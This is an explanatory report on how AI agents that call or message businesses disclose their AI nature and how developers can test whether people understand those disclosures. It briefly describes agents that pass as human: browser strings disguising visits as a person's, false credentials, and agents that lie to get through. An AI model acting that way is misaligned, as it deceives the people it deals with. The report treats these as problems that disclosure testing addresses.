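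Agents can also identify themselves to websites in ways that no person sees. A browser sends each site a user-agent string, a short line of text naming the software. An agent's developer can choose a distinctive string and publish the internet addresses the agent uses, so that a site can check one against the other. Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of only seven of the 30 agents published both. Six agents used strings like those of Google's Chrome browser and connected through home or local internet addresses, so their visits looked like a person's.

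OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only agent that signed its requests. Websites could check each signature against a key that OpenAI had published. A signature is harder to fake than a line of text, which anyone can copy, because producing a valid one requires the matching secret key.

These methods matter to website owners. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because its Comet agent did not identify itself. But the methods inform a server, not a human. If Joan's agent filled in the contact form on the plumber's website, the site could verify the signature and then send him an email that looked like any other enquiry. The site would have to add a plain statement to the email that an AI agent had filled in the form. The signature would also show only that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, not that Joan had sent it or what she had authorised.

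A more detailed credential could carry that information. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that companies accept only registered agents, whose credentials would identify the customer and set out what the agent may do. The company's software would check each request against those limits and either refuse any that exceeded them or refer them to the customer. The Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could store similar proofs. With such a system, the Korean mobile operators might not need to phone account holders back.

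*How to Count AIs* warns that a deceptive agent could present false credentials, and that businesses may prefer not to check them because checking costs money, delays sales and turns away agents that won't identify themselves. Even if the check were perfect, the plumber wouldn't learn the result unless his screen showed it, for example as "AI agent, allowed to arrange visits for Joan Pritchard".

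### What disclosure costs

When an AI agent discloses itself at the start of a call, its principal bears most of the risk that the other person will hang up. In Leybzon and colleagues' telephone survey, 29 people hung up during the introduction and only 11 of those who stayed failed to finish, so the risk is greatest in the first few seconds. A restaurant has more reason to stay on the line than a survey respondent, because it wants the booking. The roughly 80% drop in purchases on sales calls is also a poor guide to how a restaurant would respond, since those customers were being asked to spend money and the restaurant would be earning it.

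Hiding that a caller is an AI might not stop people from hanging up. AI Rudder's chief executive says, without giving figures, that people recognise an AI agent by its awkward pauses and interruptions, and then hang up. Someone who works it out during the call also has more reason to feel deceived than someone who was told at the start.

Naming the principal reduces that person's privacy. If an agent asks ten clinics about the price of a treatment, ten receptionists could learn that Joan Pritchard may need it. Google's caller refers to "a customer", which seems enough for a price check, when nobody is committing to anything. An agent that did the same could give Joan's name only to the clinic where she books. This approach would be risky for a provider in Europe, because the Commission has not made clear whether "a customer" would count as disclosing the person an agent acts for.

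Disclosure may also weaken a principal's bargaining position. In several of the repeated games described earlier, people cooperated less with AI partners, and a seller might feel freer to break a promise to Joan's agent than to Joan. Being able to chat may reduce this effect. However, these were laboratory games with fixed rounds and payoffs, unlike haggling over a bicycle. An agent that admits it wants a low price also gives the seller a reason to trust its arguments less, which is fair to the seller but costs Joan money.

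The most serious drawback of disclosure may be that companies refuse to deal with agents at all. Loosemore (2026), in *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, asks whether a legitimate customer's use of Muse might count as a "reasonable adjustment", the term in British equality law for a change that an organisation must make so that a disabled person can use its service. Loosemore also worries that people will abuse this argument. Someone who cannot speak clearly, or finds phone calls unbearable, might depend on an agent to reach their bank. Under the Korean companies' policy of answering general questions and calling the account holder back about the rest, such a person would still have to take a phone call. If companies hang up on every caller that admits to being an AI, only agents that lie will get through.

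## How to test whether a disclosure was understood

The opening suggested for Joan's agent was "Hello, this is an AI system calling for Joan Pritchard." A waiter in a noisy restaurant might catch only "calling for Joan Pritchard" and think he is talking to her secretary. The developer can find out how often this happens by making test calls and then asking the people who answered who or what they thought was calling.

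Medicine companies already do something similar with package leaflets. Since 2005, EU law has required them to consult patients about a new medicine's leaflet and give the regulator the results. The European guideline on these consultations (republished by Kosovo's medicines agency, AKPPM, 2025) describes one method. An interviewer tries out the questions on three to six people, corrects the leaflet until a group of ten gives satisfactory answers, then tests that same version on ten more.

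An agent's developer could start this way, by interviewing a few waiters and shop workers, and would find the worst faults at little cost. Twenty interviews cannot measure how much a notice changes what people believe, so a larger experiment should follow. According to the FTC, the designers of new American mortgage disclosures held 18 rounds of interviews and then tested the new versions against the old ones with 858 people.

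### Setting up the experiment

The developer recruits restaurants and randomly assigns each to one of three groups. The agent calls every restaurant to ask for a table. It gives the first group no notice that it is an AI, the second the standard notice (the product's current wording), and the third the redesigned notice. The calls without a notice are the control, and the calls with the standard notice show whether the new wording is an improvement. It may not be, since the FTC summary describes a study of an advertisement in the form of a children's game in which parents recognised the advertising less well when a spoken disclosure accompanied the written one.

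The agent should phone each restaurant only once, because a waiter who has heard the notice may tell his colleagues. It should call during opening hours and use the same voice for all three groups. People may read or hear the same words quite differently in another setting. In an experiment the FTC describes, people received a form that included an offer of further paid studies, which they could initial to show interest. They were much more likely to initial it when they got the form at their desks than at the payment window. Everyone signed the form in both places, so a researcher who counted only signatures would have concluded that the setting made no difference.

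The restaurants have to agree to take part, but if staff know that the study is about AI, they will listen for signs of it, as judges in a Turing test do. The developer could instead invite the restaurants to join a study of telephone bookings and tell them to expect a test call at some point in the next month. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) similarly recommends keeping information about the medicine out of advertisements for participants. It also recommends including enough people with limited reading skills to examine their results separately. For a calling agent, the equivalent group would be staff who speak English as a second language or have trouble hearing on the phone.

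If someone in the group without a notice asks whether the caller is an AI, the agent should answer truthfully. The developer should still count that person in that group, because removing everyone who became suspicious would exaggerate how many people the agent fools.

The developer should also keep people who don't recall the notice in the analysis, because a test of the notice needs to count them as failures. Researchers often exclude such people, which can make sense when the question is how people react to a disclosure they have taken in. *How to Disclose?* (2026), a set of experiments on AI disclosure in crowdfunding, excluded 52 people who failed a manipulation check, then repeated the analysis on the full sample.

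It is possible to estimate a notice's effect on the people who took it in without dropping anyone. This is how Rauchfleisch and Jungherr arrived at their estimate of 8.6 points for the intent disclosure. Among everyone assigned to see it, the disclosure lowered persuasion by 6.66 points on average, and it raised the share of people who reported seeing such a disclosure by 77.7 percentage points. Dividing the first number by the second gives the effect on people who recalled it because they had seen it:

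**6.66 / 0.777 ≈ 8.57 points**

The estimate would be too high if the disclosure also influenced people who had forgotten it by the end of the survey.

Some staff will hang up on the agent, and the notice may make them do so more often. If it does, a developer who questions only those who finished the call will be comparing different kinds of people in the groups with and without the notice. The interviewer should therefore phone everyone who answered the agent's call, including those who hung up after two seconds.

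### The order of the questions

A human interviewer who doesn't know which notice the restaurant got should phone within a few minutes of the call and ask for the person who took it. The interviewer should not return to earlier questions, because each question may give away something about the one before.

| Question | Error it avoids |
|---|---|
| "Who called you just now? Describe them as you would to a colleague." | Suggesting that the caller might have been an AI |
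| "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that the caller was a human?" | Forcing people who are unsure to choose a side |
| "Did the caller tell you that it was an AI?" (yes, no or don't know) | Treating a correct belief as proof that the notice worked |
| "If nobody turns up on Friday, who is responsible for the booking?" | Assuming that people who know it is an AI also know whom it acts for |
| "What was the caller trying to arrange?" | Assuming that people understood the purpose |
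| "If you had asked for a $50 deposit, could the caller have agreed to it on the spot? Why?" | Counting lucky guesses about the agent's authority |
| The same questions a week later | Mistaking a fresh memory for a lasting one |

The open description comes first because any question that mentions AI suggests the idea to people. The answers need careful scoring, since someone who says "a polite woman" may know they were talking to software. Two people who don't know which notice the restaurant received should sort the descriptions into human, AI and unclear. Software could do most of the sorting if people check a sample, as Gausen and colleagues did when they used software to grade chatbots' answers.

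The second question asks for a probability because a question with only two possible answers, like the one in the HeartBot survey, doesn't record how sure people are. A woman who was certain that HeartBot was human and one who thought it only slightly more likely than not would both have chosen "human". With a probability, the developer can set a threshold before the test, such as counting people as knowing that it was an AI only if they put the chance of a human at 20% or less.

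The recall question has to come after the belief questions, because it reveals that a notice might exist. Everyone, including people who heard no notice, should also get the questions about the principal, purpose and authority. Nearly all staff will work out from the conversation that the caller wanted a table, so the developer shouldn't credit the notice for that.

Guidance on testing medicine leaflets warns against comprehension questions that are too easy. AKPPM advises wording them differently from the leaflet, so that people can't answer by matching words. The FDA points out that people have a 50% chance of guessing a yes-or-no question correctly, and recommends asking them to explain their answer. Sherwood, an assessor at Sweden's medicines regulator, advises in the presentation *User test* against questions whose answer is "talk to your doctor". That answer sounds sensible whether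 or not someone has understood the leaflet. "I'd check with the customer" would have the same problem in a test of a disclosure.

A developer testing an on-screen AI badge could adapt the method in *Testing of Candidate Icons to Identify Acetaminophen-Containing Medicines*. Participants wrote down what they thought an icon meant when they saw it alone, on a label with blurred text and on a readable label. The same three steps would show whether people understand the badge itself or work out its meaning from the chat around it.

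#### Asking again after a week

Answering a question helps people remember the answer, so the first interview can improve the results of the second. *Between the lines*, a study of how people remember stories, avoided this by asking about each detail only once. The developer could instead interview a random half of the staff both immediately and after a week, and the other half only after a week. The second group's answers would show what people remember without an earlier interview.

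The debriefing, in which the interviewer explains the experiment and tells people what they were talking to, also complicates the repeat interview. Anyone debriefed on the first day will give the right answer a week later, so the debriefing has to wait until the last interview. This means some people will go on believing for a week that a person called them. That may be acceptable for a restaurant booking that the developer has already cancelled. If the call concerned someone's health or money, the interviewer should debrief them the same day and skip the repeat interview.

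### Scoring recall when people remember notices they never saw

The noticing rate of about 97% for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card comes from two numbers, the 97.8% of people who recalled the AI notice after seeing it and the 29.5% of the control group who recalled one anyway. If a share *n* noticed the card and the rest guessed "yes" as often as the control group did, then 0.978 = n + (1 − n) × 0.295, which gives:

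**n = (0.978 − 0.295) / (1 − 0.295) ≈ 0.97**

Researchers use the same correction for guessing in studies of perception, such as *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, which tested how faint a light mice can see. The correction assumes that people who saw no notice can only guess.

That assumption may be wrong, since a waiter might clearly remember that the caller only asked for a table. *Bayesian modeling of item heterogeneity in dichotomous recognition memory data* describes a model in which people can also recognise that something was absent, and do so as reliably as they recognise that it was present. The share who know is then simply the difference between the two rates:

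**0.978 − 0.295 ≈ 0.68**

This model fits the figures only if the other 32% of people guess "yes" 93% of the time. It also assumes that the absence of a notice is as memorable as a full-page card that stops people for ten seconds, which seems unlikely. The true rate for that card is probably much closer to 97%. Chance alone would put the first estimate between about 94% and 98%, so the choice of model matters more here than the sample size.

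Signal detection theory makes a different assumption. Everyone has some sense, weak or strong, of having seen a notice, and says "yes" if it is strong enough. People who saw a notice have a stronger sense of it on average, but the two groups overlap. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

**d′ = z(0.978) − z(0.295) ≈ 2.01 − (−0.54) = 2.55**

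Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.8% becomes about 2.01. With a d′ of 2.55, if we randomly picked one person who saw the notice and one who didn't, the first would have a stronger sense of having seen it about 96% of the time. A d′ of zero would mean that people's answers were unrelated to whether they had seen the notice. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas for this and related measures.

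The calculation assumes that the strength of people's sense of having seen a notice follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, and one yes-or-no answer per person is not enough to test this assumption. The formula also fails when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to both the "yes" and "no" counts in each group, so 0 false recalls among 68 people becomes 0.5 out of 69.

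The measures can disagree about which notice is better. The table compares the card with an invented notice from another experiment.

| | The card | Invented notice |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled it after seeing it | 97.8% | 90% |
| Recalled it without seeing it | 29.5% | 10% |
| Corrected for guessing | 97% | 89% |
| Difference between the two rates | 68 points | 80 points |
| d′ | 2.55 | 2.56 |

The card is better on one measure, worse on another and equal on the third. The rankings differ only because the two control groups differ so much. Within a single experiment, both notices share a control group, so they rank in the same order on all three measures. A developer choosing between two openings can therefore use any of the measures. Someone comparing results from different companies should report both raw rates, so that readers can calculate each measure.

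### How many people to test

The number of people depends on how large a change the developer wants to detect. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of people with correct beliefs in two groups, each group needs about:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

The 1.96 means that an experiment on a notice that has no effect would wrongly show a difference, in either direction, 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, so it would detect a real change of this size four times out of five.

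In the HeartBot survey, 66% of the women knew that they had texted an AI. To detect a rise from 66% to 86%, the developer needs:

**7.84 × (0.2244 + 0.1204) / 0.20² ≈ 68 people per group**

| Correct beliefs in the two groups | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 66% and 86% | About 68 |
| 80% and 86% | About 610 |
| 98% and 99% | About 2,300 |

The middle row might describe the standard and redesigned notices. Showing that one reasonable notice is better than another takes far more people than showing that a notice works at all. A developer with money for 200 calls could compare a notice with no notice, but would learn little about which of two good notices to use.

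If a quarter of the staff can't be reached after a week, the developer has to start with 91 people per group instead of 68. Making more than one comparison also calls for larger groups, because it raises the chance of a false result. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr allowed for this by planning their main comparisons with a 2.5% error rate instead of 5%, which would raise 68 to 82.

### Showing that a notice makes no difference

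A small experiment that finds no difference is weak evidence that a notice has no effect. If 66% of people held correct beliefs in each of two groups of 68, the 90% confidence interval for the notice's effect would still run from about −13 to +13 percentage points, so the notice could be very useful or do real harm.

To show that a notice has no important effect, the developer needs an equivalence test like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, which combines two one-sided tests. If the smallest effect that would matter is two points, one test checks whether the data rule out a rise of two points or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a fall of two points or more. With an error rate of 5% for each test, the notice passes both when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and +2.

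If 98% of people answer correctly with or without the notice, an equivalence test with a two-percentage-point limit needs about 840 people per group for 80% power. If 66% answer correctly and the limit is five points, it needs about 1,540 per group.

The limit must be fixed before anyone sees the data, since almost any notice counts as "equivalent" to no notice if the limit is wide enough. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr reported that their data would have supported a limit as narrow as 2.1 points, instead of the 3.7 they had registered. A company that wants to drop its notice benefits from a wide limit, so the regulator should set it. For an agent that makes a million calls a year, a difference of two points could mean 20,000 people.

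### People who take a human for an AI

A notice can make people suspicious of everyone who phones. Gausen and colleagues worry that people who often meet AI they can't detect will become constantly suspicious, which is tiring. Frequent notices could have a similar effect if they remind staff that any caller might be a machine.

The developer can check for this by having a human phone each restaurant a few days after the agent's call, before the debriefing, and ask for a table as usual. The interviewer then asks the first two questions again. If staff who heard a notice in the earlier call are more likely to think this caller is an AI, the notice has had a harmful effect that the main experiment would miss.

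Suppose that, without notices, staff recognise 66% of AI callers and mistake 10% of human callers for AI. With notices, they recognise 86% of AI callers but mistake 27% of humans. d′, which measures how well staff tell the two apart, is about 1.69 in both cases, so the notices have only made them readier to answer "AI". A test that measured only how many AI callers staff recognised would make the notices look successful. The extra mistakes would hurt human callers when a waiter hangs up on them or refuses to take their booking.

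If people already mistake 10% of human callers for AI, the developer needs about 565 people per group to rule out a rise of five percentage points, far more than the 68 needed for the main comparison. A small developer could share the cost with other developers, since the effect probably depends more on how common notices are than on one company's wording.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

Standards for medicine leaflets and safety symbols offer several models for testing disclosures. A leaflet passes the European test if, for each question, at least 16 of 20 people can find and understand the answer. According to Sherwood, this threshold comes from expecting 90% of people to find the information and 90% of those to understand it, which makes 81%. The American standard for safety symbols has an 85% comprehension threshold and, according to the FTC, also allows no more than 5% of people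 to have a "critical confusion", a misunderstanding that could be dangerous.

Sixteen correct answers out of 20 is weak evidence on its own that people understand a leaflet. Even if only 70% of the public understood it, at least 16 of 20 people would answer a given question correctly in nearly a quarter of tests. The FDA is stricter and wants the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above the target. If the target is 85% and the developer tests 300 people, at least 268 (89%) have to answer correctly.

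A notice can also score well on average while many people misunderstand an important part of it. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an FDA test of a label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Among 710 people, 98.2% understood that they should give the first dose, but only 81.1% understood the whole sequence of checking the person, giving the drug and calling for help. The label met six of its eight targets. An AI agent's notice could fail in the same way if nearly everyone knew that the agent was an AI but a third thought it could promise a deposit.

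The thresholds in the next table are proposals, and no regulator has adopted them. The 67% and 85% thresholds come from the standards for safety symbols. The 95% threshold is a judgement for calls where a mistake could do lasting harm.

| Stakes | Example | Correct answers to each question | Critical confusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Booking a table | More than 67% | Less than 10% |
| Medium | Buying, selling or changing an account | More than 85% | Less than 5% |
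| High | Medical care, large debts, or people likely to be vulnerable | More than 95% | Less than 2% |

The whole confidence interval should be on the passing side of the threshold, as in the FDA's guidance. A high score on one question should not make up for a low score on another. For an agent, critical confusions would include believing that a human is calling, or that the agent can agree to something it can't. The notice should not raise the share of humans mistaken for AI by more than five percentage points at any level. If people deal with the same agent repeatedly and the stakes are high, their answers after a week should also pass.

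Official wording should have to pass the test too. Yang and colleagues cite a comparison of the European Commission's own leaflet design with an alternative, each tested on 20 people. At least 16 of the 20 answered correctly on only 3 of 15 key points with the Commission's design, and on 8 with the alternative. In another study they cite, people liked having a summary at the top of a leaflet, although it didn't help them find or understand information, so asking people which notice they prefer can't replace testing whether they understand it.

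Passing the test would not show that people act sensibly on what they understood. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* notes that people can score highly on questions about a label but do worse at deciding whether the medicine suits them. Yang and colleagues found no study directly showing that better medicine information reduces medication errors. The developer could record whether staff who understood the agent's limits asked Joan about the deposit, but should report that separately from comprehension.

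Companies may object to the cost. RAPS, a professional body for people who work in regulation, reports that an association of American medicine makers called the FDA's demands for such studies unclear and overly burdensome. Fixed thresholds would make the demands clearer. To limit the burden, AKPPM lets a company rely on tests of a similar leaflet when it can justify doing so. Similarly, two agents with the same opening and kind of voice could share a test, but a new, more human voice should require another test.

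### Whether it is right to tell some people nothing

The group that hears no notice is the hardest part of the experiment to defend ethically, because the developer deliberately leaves people with a belief that may be false. Ethics committees have approved such studies, including those by Suzuki and colleagues and by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who afterwards told all participants about the different groups and repeated that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them.

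People who agree to a study of telephone bookings without being told about the AI have not fully consented, since they might have refused had they known. The argument for accepting this partial consent is that they have little to lose. A restaurant loses a few minutes and perhaps a table, and the developer can pay for the time and cancel the booking at once. After the debriefing, staff should be able to have their answers deleted. The same argument would not justify letting a lonely person believe for a week that a companion chatbot was human.

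Many tests don't need a control group. The FDA describes label comprehension studies as uncontrolled, meaning everyone sees the label, because the aim is to learn whether enough people understand it. A regulator checking the proposed thresholds could do the same. A control group is needed only to measure how much the notice changed people's beliefs, which matters when researchers are deciding whether a kind of notice is worth requiring. One careful experiment for each kind of service might be enough, and it could be small where many people are mistaken.

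This also fits the European exception for research. A university could measure headroom with a system built for the purpose, and companies could then compare different notices on their own customers.

### AI-simulated participants

Before testing a disclosure on real waiters, a developer can try it on language models playing waiters, which would cost almost nothing and deceive nobody. The simulations may reveal that "calling for Joan" is ambiguous, or that one question gives away the answer to the next. A model can also play awkward callers to show whether the agent still discloses that it is an AI when someone interrupts.

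A simulated waiter that receives the call as text gets every word of the notice, whereas a real waiter may be carrying plates or straining to hear over the kitchen, and may forget the notice within a week. The simulated answers may also reflect what the model has learned about how people are supposed to react to AI. However many waiters the developer simulates, their answers can't be used to estimate how often real people notice, believe and remember a disclosure.

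One could check a simulation by using it to predict the result of a finished experiment, such as the test in which only 24% of people picked out the greeting that called Sara a chatbot. A correct prediction would be convincing only if the published result was not in the model's training data.

Participants in a real test may also use AI to write their answers. Software flagged 0.7% of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants who wrote fewer than 50 words for possible AI use, but 18.7% of those who wrote more than 200. Short spoken answers to an interviewer should reduce the problem. In an online test, the developer should report the results with and without the flagged participants, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did.

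### Complaints and call logs

If a company runs an agent for a year and nobody complains about its notice, that is only weak evidence that people understood it. Sherwood warns medicine companies that people who haven't complained are not necessarily satisfied. The warning applies even more to disclosure notices, because when one fails, people don't realize that anything is wrong.

Call logs are more useful than questionnaires. They show whether the notice played to the end or a greeting cut it off, which a questionnaire can't reliably establish. They also show how soon people hung up and how many asked "Are you a real person?" after the agent had told them it was an AI. Some of those people will have missed the notice and others will have doubted it, so the developer should phone a sample to find out which. Remarks such as "tell your boss we're full" can reveal that someone who never asked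 thought the caller was human.

Because logs cover every call, a company can randomly alternate between two notices and detect small differences in these signs that would be too expensive to find by interview. It should first check in the main experiment that the signs correlate with what people say they believe. If fewer people ask whether the caller is real, the new notice may be clearer, or the new voice may be so convincing that nobody thinks to ask.
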